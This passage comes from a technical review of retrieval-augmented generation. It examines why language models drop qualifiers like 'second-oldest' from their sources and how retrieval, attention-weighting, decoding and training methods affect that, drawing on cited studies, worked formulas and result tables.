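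The same resistance could make a reader reject a true passage that conflicts with an oversimplified memory. If that were common, telling the reader to put the documents ahead of its memory should help it correct its errors. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two 8B models and 500 questions. The documents-first prompt made the models adopt false answers more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but did not clearly increase how often accurate passages corrected a wrong answer. This is some evidence against memory being a major cause of errors when the passages are accurate.

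Models sometimes correct a source without telling the user. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones, then asked models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. If a text called Confucius an American philosopher, for instance, a summary might call him Chinese, which is true but unfaithful. GPT-4o's summaries restored the original entity in 5.35% of cases, about twice the rate for GPT-4o-mini. Llama models showed a similar difference between 8B and 1B. Memory would explain this pattern, because larger models know more, but concentration gives no particular reason to expect it.

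The 5.35% includes entities that the summary left out, so the rate among those it mentioned must be higher. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of the altered entities in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% of those in the last quarter. This is probably partly because summaries mention more from the beginning. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their rates. Li and colleagues altered entities, not qualifiers, so their figures show that silent correction happens but not how often it removes a word like "second-".

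Memory for facts cannot explain every lost qualifier. Belem and colleagues found that models changed the certainty of radiology sentences about individual patients, whom the models are unlikely to have learned about in training. A preference for common phrases might explain such cases. "The oldest college" is probably more common in training text than "the second-oldest college", and this preference would affect invented colleges too. Researchers could test this by comparing "vice-president" with "vice-treasurer". Dropping "vice-" changes the meaning in the same way in both, but a model that prefers common phrases should drop it more often from "vice-treasurer", which is rarer.

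### Copying that fails inside the network

Even if the reader picks up "second" from the passage, it may still not write the word. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from other tokens, including those in the passages, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Researchers think these networks hold much of the model's parametric memory. "Second" could go missing because no attention head passed its information on, or because later processing outweighed it.

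Some heads seem to specialise in fetching. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified these "retrieval heads" by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking a question that only this sentence answers. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the exact test. When the model writes a token, the researchers find the source token that each head attends to most. If that token belongs to the hidden sentence and matches the one the model writes, the head has copied it. A head's score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies:

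score(h) = |g_h ∩ a| ÷ |a|

Here, a is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and g_h is the set that head h copied. A head that copied seven of the eight tokens in a sentence about Hartwell would score 0.875, even if the one it missed was "second".

Later training seems to preserve these heads, since versions of a model tuned for chat or for longer texts used the same ones as the original. But the test finds only heads that copy text exactly. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a source, which RAG answers often require.

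Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied how attention heads and feed-forward networks behave when a RAG answer goes wrong. They ran Llama 2 7B on answers from RAGTruth and computed two scores:

- The external context score takes the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most and measures how closely their average representation matches that of the word being written.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predicted probabilities for the next word.

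The external context score was higher in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in unfaithful answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks add too much from memory while information from the passages gets lost. They also found that the heads usually attended to the right information, and that the model lost it afterwards.

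That last finding distinguishes failed copying from concentration. If concentration caused an error, the reader would have given the limiting words little weight from the start, whereas if copying failed later, attention to those words could be high even though removing them would barely change the answer. Researchers could look for this combination with existing attribution methods. The results would be clearest when the limit has its own sentence, because removing that sentence would leave the wording of the claim intact.

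The evidence from *ReDeEP* is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, the external context score compares the source with the word the model wrote, so an unsupported word will tend to score low whatever caused it. Second, when Sun and colleagues disturbed the heads and feed-forward networks directly, the model assigned lower probabilities to faithful answers. This shows that these parts matter for faithful writing, but not that they caused the errors the model makes without interference.

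In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads and let the models write full answers. An automatic checker then measured the share of sentences that the documents supported.

| Model | No heads off | 100 retrieval heads off | 100 other heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 35.9% | 77.1% |
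| Llama 2 13B | 80.1% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 86.4% | 51.5% | 88.2% |

Switching off the retrieval heads did far more damage than switching off the same number of other heads, so the effect did not come only from breaking a tenth of the smallest model. The resulting errors also resembled natural ones. With the retrieval heads off, 36% of errors were fabricated, 50% were "incomplete" and 14% contradicted the documents, compared with 40%, 48% and 12% of natural errors.

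This similarity is limited evidence because the researchers classified only 50 natural errors, and quite different faults could produce a similar mix of three broad types. The "incomplete" type covers answers that were partly faithful and partly invented, so its total is not a count of lost qualifiers.

Stronger evidence comes from the training method that Huang and colleagues built on this result, called RHIO. They used a model with its retrieval heads switched off to write 5,677 unfaithful answers. They then trained the model on both faithful and unfaithful answers, with a marker at the start of each to show which kind it was. When the trained model answers a question, it computes a score for each possible next token under both markers and combines them:

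final score = 1.2 × (score under the faithful marker) − 0.2 × (score under the unfaithful marker)

Suppose "oldest" scores 2.2 under the faithful marker and "second" scores 2.0, so the model would normally write "oldest". Under the unfaithful marker, "oldest" scores 3.0 and "second" scores 1.0. The final scores are then 2.04 for "oldest" and 2.20 for "second", so the model writes "second" and keeps the qualifier.

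For Llama 2 7B, ordinary training on faithful answers gave a faithfulness score of 73.0%. Adding the unfaithful answers raised it to 80.0%, and combining the two scores raised it to 82.4%, about the same as GPT-4o. Unfaithful answers made by swapping names gave only 73.4% without combining scores. Answers written with the retrieval heads off were therefore much better training material, which suggests that they resemble the model's real errors in some useful way. The gain in faithfulness came with some loss of content. On one of the five question sets, the model's answers covered 42.1% of the points in human reference answers, down from 47.9% with ordinary training.

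The evidence for *ReDeEP*'s account of feed-forward networks is weaker. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured feed-forward activity as models wrote the number of the source they were citing. It was higher for correct citations than for wrong ones in both Llama models they tested. They suggest that memory can confirm what a passage contains as well as compete with it. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns whole answers and the other only citation numbers, and they measure feed-forward activity differently. But strong feed-forward activity is not a reliable sign of an error.

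Dassen and colleagues also built a detector of wrong citations from four internal measurements. Semmar and Sanjuan repeated the test in *Réévaluation de FACTUM* and extended it to two models from another developer, Mistral. Each figure below is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

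| Model | Original | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Ministral 3B | Not tested | 0.50 |
| Ministral 8B | Not tested | 0.48 |

Semmar and Sanjuan describe the trends as largely reproducible on Llama, but the detector did only slightly better than chance there and no better than chance on Ministral. Differences in implementation may account for some of the drop, especially on Ministral, where they had to reconstruct some internal measurements. Even so, using these signals to diagnose lost qualifiers in an unfamiliar model would be unwise.

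### A qualifier that never reaches the reader

A reader cannot preserve a limit that is missing from its prompt. A limit can go missing when a system cuts documents into pieces, and the cutting rules determine which limits are at risk. Elchafei and colleagues used 300-token pieces that overlapped by 50 tokens, so the first piece contains tokens 1 to 300 and the second contains tokens 251 to 550.

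Suppose a guidebook has the sentence "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state" at tokens 231 to 240 and "This ranking covers only public colleges" at tokens 322 to 330. The claim is only in the first piece, and the limit is only in the next one. When a user asks which college is the state's oldest, the search retrieves the piece with the claim because it closely matches the question. The piece with the limit is mostly about student housing and doesn't rank in the top five. The reader then answers that Hartwell is the state's oldest college, which its prompt supports, although the guidebook makes that claim only about public colleges.

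The risk depends on how much text the claim and its limit span together. Let this be L tokens, with pieces of n tokens that overlap by o. If the claim is equally likely to start anywhere in a long document, the chance that no single piece contains both is

(L − o − 1) ÷ (n − o), for L between o + 1 and n + 1

In the guidebook, L is 100, so the chance is 49 ÷ 250, or about 20%. For a span of 200 tokens it is about 60%. For a span of 51 tokens or fewer it is zero, because the overlap always keeps the two together in at least one piece.

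A limit in the next sentence is therefore fairly safe under these settings, but not completely. If the claim falls within the overlap, it appears in two pieces. The limit may be in only one of them, and the search could retrieve the other. Systems that cut documents without overlap can separate even neighbouring sentences.

Condensing the passages creates a similar risk. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which a small model summarises the documents before they are passed to the model that answers the question. On questions from the same collection as the experiment with retrieval heads, Llama 2 7B scored 63.5% for faithfulness with the summaries and 80.1% with the full documents. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate parts of the study with somewhat different prompts. The score also doesn't separate lost qualifiers from other errors, but the gap gives some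 reason to suspect the summaries.

If missing text caused the error, the qualifier should be in the original document but absent from the prompt, and supplying the missing sentence should often restore it. If the qualifier was in the prompt but not in the answer, missing text cannot be the cause, although concentration could be. Missing text is the easiest of the rival causes to confirm or rule out, because checking it requires only a record of each prompt. The audit of AI Overviews had no such record.

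### A question that invites the stronger claim

The user's question may itself encourage the error. "When did Hartwell become the state's oldest college?" presupposes that Hartwell is the oldest. A careful reader would reply that it is only the second-oldest. If the reader instead replies "in 1821", it accepts the false premise without using the word "oldest", so checking the answer alone would miss the error.

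A request for brevity could have a similar effect, because a qualifier is often the easiest part of a claim to cut. "Hartwell is the oldest college" is shorter than "Hartwell is the oldest public college, though two private ones are older". Neither effect requires a change in how the reader weighs its passages, so the rate of lost qualifiers should change with the question or the length limit even when the passages and their measured weights stay the same.

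This is mostly conjecture so far. Experiments show that the wording of instructions matters, but they change other things as well. In *RAG-Stress*, switching between the two prompts while keeping the same passages changed how often models adopted a false answer by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. Those prompts concerned which source to trust, not how long or confident the answer should be. In tests by Belem and colleagues, news style raised the rate of certainty changes, but it also involves more than brevity. Plain language for patients lowered the rate, so asking for simplicity does not always remove the hedge.

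Training could also create a general preference for confident answers. Many developers use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. If the people or models choosing between answers tend to favour the unhedged one, the trained model will learn to drop hedges.

In theory, even a slight preference can have a large effect. One common method, direct preference optimisation, has a setting β that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose two answers differ only in the hedge, and judges prefer the unhedged one with probability p. If training ran until it fitted those preferences perfectly, it would multiply the odds of the unhedged answer by

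[p ÷ (1 − p)]^(1/β)

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that dropped the hedge in 5% of such answers would now drop it in about 75%. The 60% preference is an assumption, and real training usually stops well short of this limit.

Huang and colleagues used this method with β = 0.1, but their preferred answers were the faithful ones and the rejected answers came from models with retrieval heads switched off. Faithfulness rose on all five sets of questions for Llama 2 13B, by 0.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Preference training can therefore make a model more faithful if the preferred answers are more faithful. The experiment did not test whether ordinary preference data favours answers without qualifiers.

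In a direct test, researchers would give the same passages to a model before and after preference training. They could ask a neutral question, such as "How does Hartwell's age compare with that of other colleges in the state?", and one that presupposes that Hartwell is the oldest, each with and without a one-sentence limit. They would need to measure the weight on each passage every time, because a question about "the oldest college" might also increase the weight on sentences that contain those words, in which case the question would cause the loss by increasing concentration. They should also use the same passages for every question, since a new search could retrieve different ones.

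### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Prediction that concentration does not make | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory overrides the passage | Losses are more common when the model gives the unqualified claim without any passages, and cannot occur this way for invented facts | Models sometimes override or silently correct a source, but Wu and colleagues found that they rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right; Li and colleagues tested entities, not qualifiers |
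| Copying fails inside the network | The reader attends to the limiting words, but removing them barely changes the answer | Huang and colleagues showed that retrieval heads matter for faithfulness; Sun and colleagues found signs that information gets lost after the heads attend to it; neither study counted lost qualifiers |
| The qualifier never reaches the reader | The limit is in the document but not in the prompt | Certain to happen under some cutting rules, but its share of real errors is unknown |
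| The question or training favours a short, confident claim | Losses change with the question, length limit or preference training, while the passages and their weights stay the same | Mostly conjecture; Zhou and colleagues showed that instructions affect which source a model follows, but did not test brevity or presuppositions |

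## Does it help to change the passages or the weight each one gets?

If a qualifier is lost because it never reached the model, the system should keep more of the text around each sentence. If the model received the qualifier but gave it too little weight, the system could highlight the evidence, cut competing text or change the attention weights. Researchers have tried all of these, and most of the methods produced more correct answers. But the expected answer was usually a name, a date or a choice between options, so a method could score better while losing more qualifiers.

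### Keeping a sentence's surroundings

*Reconstructing Context* (2025) describes Contextual Retrieval, a method from the AI company Anthropic that adds context before the search. A language model uses the whole document to write a short note about each piece, and the system puts the note in front of the piece before indexing it. For the guidebook piece that calls Hartwell the state's oldest college, a good note would mention that the guidebook ranks only public colleges.

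*CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of legal search, cites results from Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers. With the notes, the search left relevant material out of its top 20 results 35% less often. Using the notes in a keyword index as well brought the reduction to 49%, and also reordering the results with another model brought it to 67%. With a 67% reduction, a search that used to miss 6% of the relevant pieces would miss about 2%.

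Late chunking adds context without adding text. The system runs the whole document through the model that turns text into lists of numbers before cutting it into pieces, so each piece's numbers also reflect the text around it. This could help the search find the guidebook's sentence about public colleges, which barely matches a question about the oldest college when indexed alone. But late chunking changes only the index, so if the search still returns just the Hartwell piece, the reader sees the same words as before. A Contextual Retrieval note can bring the limit into the prompt if the note mentions the limit and the system passes the note to the reader.

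Other systems rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, a task that Choi and colleagues defined. The guidebook's claim would become "Hartwell is the oldest public college in the state", and splitting the text between sentences could no longer separate the claim from its limit. But the rewriting model may drop the limit, as the models tested by Belem and colleagues often did with hedges. Because the system rewrites its documents before anyone asks a question, any later answer that uses the sentence could repeat the mistake.

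Even stand-alone statements seem to need context in the index. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that searches worked poorly when the system cut documents into such statements and indexed each one separately. Including the surrounding text in each piece's embedding generally improved searches across a collection. These studies measured whether the search found the right text, so they provide little evidence about how a reader would then handle a qualifier.

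Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoRAG*, keep the original sentences but score each one together with the rest of its passage:

score = α × (match between question and sentence) + (1 − α) × (match between question and rest of passage)

On Natural Questions, the search found the most relevant material when α, the weight on the sentence's own match, was about 0.8. Suppose the sentence "The ranking covers only public colleges" matches a question about the oldest college at 0.30, while the rest of its passage, which discusses Hartwell, matches at 0.70. The sentence scores 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.38. It ranks above a sentence with 0.35 on both parts, which would have ranked higher if each sentence had been scored alone.

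However, the surrounding text affects only the ranking. The reader model receives the top 30 sentences without it, so a limit stated in another sentence is lost unless that sentence also makes the top 30. Yao and colleagues give the example of two passages about the television series *Chicago Fire*, where "the season" means season 4 in one and season 2 in the other. Even if ParetoRAG ranks the right sentence first, that sentence alone doesn't show which season it describes.

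The researchers tested four models with three search systems on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two passages. Accuracy rose in 21 of the 24 combinations, although the prompts were less than a third as long. For example, with Vicuna-13B and one of the search systems, it rose from 41.0% to 44.2% on Natural Questions. All three declines involved Llama 2 13B. The researchers also measured fluency and word overlap with reference answers on another set of questions. They did not measure qualifiers, but they acknowledge that splitting passages into sentences may weaken the logic connecting those sentences.

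### Highlighting or extracting the evidence

A system can also point the reader to the important sentences and leave everything else in place. Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu (2025), in *Say Less, Mean More*, choose sentences that match the words of the question, then look for further sentences that cover any words still unmatched. They put markers around the chosen sentences and give the reader the full passages. They also tried giving the reader only the chosen sentences. On PubHealth, a set of health claims to judge true or false, accuracy was as follows:

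| Reader | Full passages | Full passages with highlights | Highlighted sentences alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 66.4% | 54.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 46.9% | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.1% | 76.1% | 62.2% |

Removing the surrounding text lowered scores by 7 to 14 percentage points compared with highlighting the chosen sentences. Llama and Mistral did worse with the chosen sentences alone than with the passages without any highlights. On multiple-choice science questions, the drop from removing the surrounding text was only 0.3 to 3.3 points.

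Highlighting sometimes reduced accuracy. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, these three readers scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower with it. For a question about the occupation of Antonio Álvarez Alonso, a pianist, the method also highlighted a sentence about a canoeist with a similar name. When the passages came from a keyword search, highlighting lowered Llama's accuracy on PubHealth from 67.9% to 61.9%. Riaz and colleagues suspect that highlights can make a reader rely on poor passages when its own knowledge is better.

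The method also had trouble with negation and contrast. For a question about which human activity would benefit the environment, it chose a sentence about humans driving plants and animals to extinction. A human evaluator rated the highlights for 20 PubHealth claims and found 8 of the sets "bad". A set could be rated "bad" for including irrelevant sentences, or sentences that seem to support a claim only because the highlights omit a nearby negation. Omitting a negation closely resembles losing a qualifier in the next sentence, but the ratings don't show how many of the 8 sets had this error. Highlighting does leave the negation in the prompt, where the reader may notice it.

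Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small model to highlight a limited amount of text. Its only reward was the reader's score on the task, so highlighting a qualifier was rewarded only if it improved that score. The highlights improved results on product recommendations and on questions about long documents. Giving the reader only the highlighted text worked less well overall than keeping all the text. It could help with recommendations, where one useful clue may be buried in a long purchase history, but it could hurt on questions that needed several connected facts.

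Extraction methods shorten the input deliberately. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, had a model write several candidate extracts for each question and trained it to prefer the ones with the best combined score on three measures:

- Faithfulness is a checking model's estimate of how well the passages support the extract.
- Helpfulness is how much the extract raises the probability of the expected answer.
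- Conciseness is how similar the extract is to a one-sentence answer written from the question and the expected answer.

The helpfulness formula simplifies to

helpfulness = P(answer | question, extract) ÷ [P(answer | question, extract) + P(answer | question)]

Suppose the question asks for the state's oldest college, and the model gives the expected answer, "Hartwell", a probability of 0.2 without any passages. An extract that contains only the claim raises the probability to 0.8, for a helpfulness score of 0.80. If adding the sentence about public colleges lowers the probability to 0.6, the score is only 0.75. Conciseness also favours the shorter extract, since the one-sentence answer would be "Hartwell is the oldest college in the state". Only the faithfulness score could favour keeping the limit, and only if the checking model detects that the limit matters.

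SEER's extracts were on average 9.25 times shorter than the full passages. With Flan-T5 as the reader, exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 41.4% to 43.2%, while the word-overlap score on HotpotQA fell slightly, from 57.0 to 56.2.

A later method, EviOmni, has the extractor write out its reasoning about the passages before it extracts anything. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found in a pilot that this raised the share of extracts containing the expected answer from 70.8% to 75.2% on Natural Questions. In the main test, a reader with 1.5 billion parameters matched the expected answer exactly 41.1% of the time with EviOmni, 36.9% with SEER and 42.0% with the full passages. SEER's earlier advantage over full passages disappeared, perhaps because the researchers had trained this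 reader to answer from full passages.

EviOmni's extracts on Natural Questions were 38 times shorter than the passages. At that ratio, five 100-word passages would shrink to about 13 words in total. The guidebook's claim about Hartwell and the sentence that limits it to public colleges total 14 words, which is slightly too long to fit. Neither extraction study counted how many qualifiers its extracts kept.

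In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the condition attached to a fact survives when a model shortens the text. They built 1,364 cases with invented names, each about 21 paragraphs long. One fact in each case held only under a stated condition, and a separate paragraph made clear that it did not hold otherwise. Some models were specialised compressors trained to shorten passages, and others were general models given worked examples of what to keep.

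| Model | Times shorter | Condition kept | All necessary evidence kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RECOMP, which rewrites | 30.2 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| RECOMP, which copies sentences | 12.3 | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| EXIT, which copies sentences | 12.7 | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| BRIEF-Pro, which rewrites | 12.6 | 61.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 24.9 | 50.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8 | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.0 | 85.2% | 71.2% |

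This is the strongest evidence that shortening the input loses qualifiers. Even the best model lost the condition in about one case in seven, although the texts averaged only about 2,500 tokens. Copying sentences word for word did not prevent this, because a compressor can leave out the sentence with the condition. Man and colleagues also found that related pieces of evidence were less likely to both be kept when they were further apart, so a limit in a passage far from the claim it qualifies is probably more likely to be lost.

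Some failures in the table would not mislead a reader, because a model also fails if it drops the claim along with its condition. The tests did not include SEER, EviOmni or ParetoRAG, but all three remove text and could lose qualifiers in the same way.

### Changing the attention weights

Some methods leave the text alone and change how the reader weighs it. BEE-RAG does this by controlling entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. For weights a₁ to a_n that add up to 1,

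H = −Σ_j a_j log₂ a_j

With two passages, entropy is 0 bits if one has all the weight and 1 bit if they share it equally. With weights of 0.8 on passage A and 0.2 on passage B, entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits.

Adding passages usually raises entropy, even if they are useless. Suppose eight more arrive, each with the same score as B. A still has four times the weight of any other passage, but its share falls to 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31, and entropy rises to 3.1 bits. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *BEE-RAG*, argue that this dilution is a major reason why readers do worse with long inputs. Their method adds an importance factor β to the attention score of each token:

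α_ij = exp(s(q_i, k_j) + β_j) ÷ Σ_m exp(s(q_i, k_m) + β_m)

All tokens in a passage share the same factor β. The more passages there are, the more these factors must differ to keep entropy steady. In the example with ten passages, raising A's factor by about 3.1 brings entropy back to 0.72 bits. But A then has 91% of the weight, and B's share falls from 8% to 1%. If B contains the limit, this adjustment makes the reader more likely to miss it. Raising B's factor too would have protected it, so the result depends on how the system judges importance.

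In the version that needs no training, the reader scores each passage separately. It answers a prompt such as "Does the passage support the answer to the question?", and the probability of "yes" determines β. The guidebook's note about public colleges would probably get a low score. Wang and colleagues chose to score passages separately, and without this step the average exact-match rate fell from 31.4% to 29.9%.

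Across four sets of questions, this version raised average exact matches from 28.7% to 31.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 26.4% to 30.2% for Llama 3 8B. The advantage over ordinary RAG grew with the number of documents. (BERAG is a different method, in which the weights change with each word of the answer.) The tests measured only exact matches and word overlap, so they don't show whether the extra focus made the models drop qualifiers.

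ReFilter weighs individual tokens instead of whole passages. In this method, from Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, a separate small model encodes the passages, and a gate gives each of their tokens a weight based on its score:

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

The system adds up the weighted tokens and feeds the total into the reader's internal state, so the passages never appear in the prompt. Unlike attention weights, the gates need not add up to 1. If the only two tokens were "oldest", with a score of 2.2, and "second", with a score of 1.4, attention would give them weights of 0.69 and 0.31, while their gates would be 0.90 and 0.80. If the score for "oldest" then rose to 4, the attention weight on "second" would fall to 0.07, but its gate would stay at 0.80.

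This independence is only partial, because ReFilter rescales the total to a standard size. A larger contribution from "oldest" therefore makes the one from "second" relatively smaller. Training also penalises high gate values, so the filter is unlikely to learn to keep "second" unless the word helps produce the expected answer.

In an example where the answer was "Iraq", the gates gave that word consistently high weight, but their weights were otherwise more even than an ordinary reader's attention. That attention was concentrated on a few tokens, often unrelated to the answer. When Chen and colleagues trained the filter on each set of questions, its average word-overlap score with Llama 3 8B was 36.9, compared with 33.3 when they used general training data and 30.3 for ordinary RAG. For the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, general training gave no advantage (34.2 versus 34.3).

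Token filtering was better on average than passage filtering, but not on HotpotQA, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 20.4 with token filtering and 23.0 with passage filtering. One possible reason is that token filtering removes words that connect one fact to another. If so, it may also remove qualifiers, though the study did not measure this.

### Which methods should protect a qualifier?

BEE-RAG concentrates weight more sharply on passages that seem to contain the answer, while ReFilter spreads weight more smoothly over tokens but still favours the answer itself. Whether either method helps preserve a qualifier should depend on where the qualifier appears.

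If "second-" is in the favoured sentence, BEE-RAG should make little difference. It adds the same β to "second" and "oldest", so β cancels out of their ratio:

weight on "second" ÷ weight on "oldest" = exp(score of "second" − score of "oldest")

The method therefore does not directly correct a reader model that weighs the words of a sentence unevenly. Token gates could do so, but only if their training rewarded full claims instead of short answers such as "Hartwell".

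If the limit is in another passage, spreading the weight evenly may help, but irrelevant passages then get more weight too. The better aim is to concentrate on the claim and its limit together, which requires a method that recognises the limit as relevant. The predictions for the main methods are:

| Method | Limit in the same sentence | Limit elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual Retrieval | Little effect | Helps if the note states the limit and reaches the reader |
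| Rewriting sentences to stand alone | Risky if the rewriting model drops words | Helps if the rewriting model includes the limit |
| ParetoRAG | Keeps the limit in the prompt | Loses it unless the limiting sentence ranks high enough |
| Highlighting whole sentences | Little effect | Harmful if only the claim is highlighted, helpful if both are |
| SEER and EviOmni | May drop the limit while writing the extract | Likely to drop it |
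| BEE-RAG | Little effect | Harmful unless the limiting passage scores as important |
| ReFilter | Depends on the gate for the limiting word | Depends on the gates for the limiting sentence |

Highlighting would be the easiest way to test these predictions, because it leaves the text unchanged. Using the invented guidebook facts, researchers could highlight nothing, the claim alone, or the claim and its limit. If the concentration hypothesis is right, highlighting the claim alone will make the model drop the limit more often when the limit is in another passage, and highlighting both will make it do so less often. Researchers would again need removal tests to confirm that the highlights had changed the weights.

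## Can decoding, prompting or training keep a model closer to its sources?

A system can also leave the passages unchanged and change how the model writes from them. Researchers have tried new decoding rules, prompts and training methods, mostly to stop the model's memory from overriding the passages. Several of these work well for that purpose, but they help less when a competing passage causes the model to drop a qualifier, and some could make that problem worse.

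### Discounting what the model would have written anyway

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which needs no extra training. At each step, the model predicts the next word twice, once with the passages D and once without them. The method then favours words that the passages made more likely:

new P(y) ∝ P(y | q, D)^(1 + a) ÷ P(y | q)^a

Both predictions also depend on the answer generated so far. The system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and raising it strengthens the correction.

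Suppose the model remembers Hartwell as the state's oldest college, but a passage calls it the second-oldest. With a = 1 and invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| | "oldest" | "second-oldest" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the passages | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Without the passages | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Before rescaling | 0.50² ÷ 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.40² ÷ 0.05 = 3.20 |
| Share between the two words | 0.12 | 0.88 |

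The correction restores the qualifier because "oldest" came mostly from memory, but the method does not counter concentration. Suppose that, without the passages, the model gives both words a probability of 0.10 for Hartwell. "Oldest" then leads only because a competing passage contains it. The results before rescaling are 2.5 for "oldest" and 1.6 for "second-oldest", so the share of "oldest" rises from 0.56 to 0.61. With these passages and a = 1, "second-oldest" wins only if the model without the passages gives "oldest" more than 1.25², or about 1.56, times the probability of "second-oldest".

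It could even remove a hedge. Suppose the model gives "may reduce" a probability of 0.55 and "reduces" 0.45 with the passages, but 0.70 and 0.20 without them. After the correction, "reduces" has a share of 0.70. The method discounts "may", even though the passages support it, because the model would probably have written it without them.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions whose source documents contained a randomly substituted answer. LLaMA 30B gave the substituted answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. They set a to 1 for these questions and to 0.5 for news summaries, where automatic scores for factual accuracy also rose. With ordinary decoding, one summary of an actor's obituary added an age that the article did not mention, and context-aware decoding left it out. The models tested are old, and the tests did not count lost qualifiers.

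### Contrasting the passages with one another

Context-aware decoding treats the passages as a single block, so it can't settle a disagreement between them. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, contrast individual passages instead. Their method gives each passage the sum of two scores, both between 0 and 1:

- Document confidence is the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" when a prompt asks whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question.
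- Token confidence is high when the passage, read alone, leads the model to strongly favour one next word.

At each step, the method finds the passages with the highest and lowest totals and adjusts every possible next word:

new score = score from all passages + ε × (score from the top passage − score from the bottom passage)

Here ε is the difference between the two totals. The scores are logarithmic, so the adjustment multiplies and divides probabilities.

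In the earlier two-passage example, passage A described Hartwell as its state's oldest college and passage B as the country's second-oldest. The answer depends almost entirely on which passage the method ranks higher. Suppose that, given both passages, the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "oldest" and 0.40 to "second-oldest" for Hartwell's rank in the country. With ε at 0.5, the share of "second-oldest" in their combined probability rises from 0.44 to about 0.93 if B has the highest total and A the lowest. It falls to about 0.05 if the method ranks A above B by the same margin.

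This could be a problem when the limit is in another passage. As with BEE-RAG, the guidebook's note about public colleges would probably get a low score. If it had the lowest total, the method would subtract its influence and make "public" less likely.

To test the method, Li and colleagues built DRQA from 568 invented facts about companies. Each question came with a correct document, others that were outdated or false, and some that were irrelevant. Accuracy with five documents was:

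| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Dual-confidence decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |

Context-aware decoding made almost no difference, as expected, because the models had no memory of the invented facts. Dynamic contrastive decoding, an earlier method that also contrasts passages, did worse than ordinary decoding for two of the three models. Most of the new method's advantage came from document confidence. For Qwen3.5-2B, document confidence alone did about as well as both scores together, while token confidence alone lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. The new method requires a separate prediction from every document for each word, and even in the best result, only about one answer in five was correct.

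DRQA involves qualifiers. Its false documents contain mild hedges, and its outdated ones contain figures that were correct on the document's date. A model that reports an old figure as current has dropped the date, but the accuracy scores count these errors together with all others.

### Asking the model to highlight or quote

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompting method called highlighted chain of thought. Following eight worked examples in the prompt, the model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts.

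One problem asked for the largest value of an expression when four numbers add up to 10, and stated that three of them are zero. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored this condition and gave an answer above 27,000. With highlighting, it used the condition and correctly answered 0. Ignoring a stated condition is much like losing a qualifier. Across four models, highlighting raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average on one set of maths problems with added conditions, compared with 2 to 3 points on most other kinds of task.

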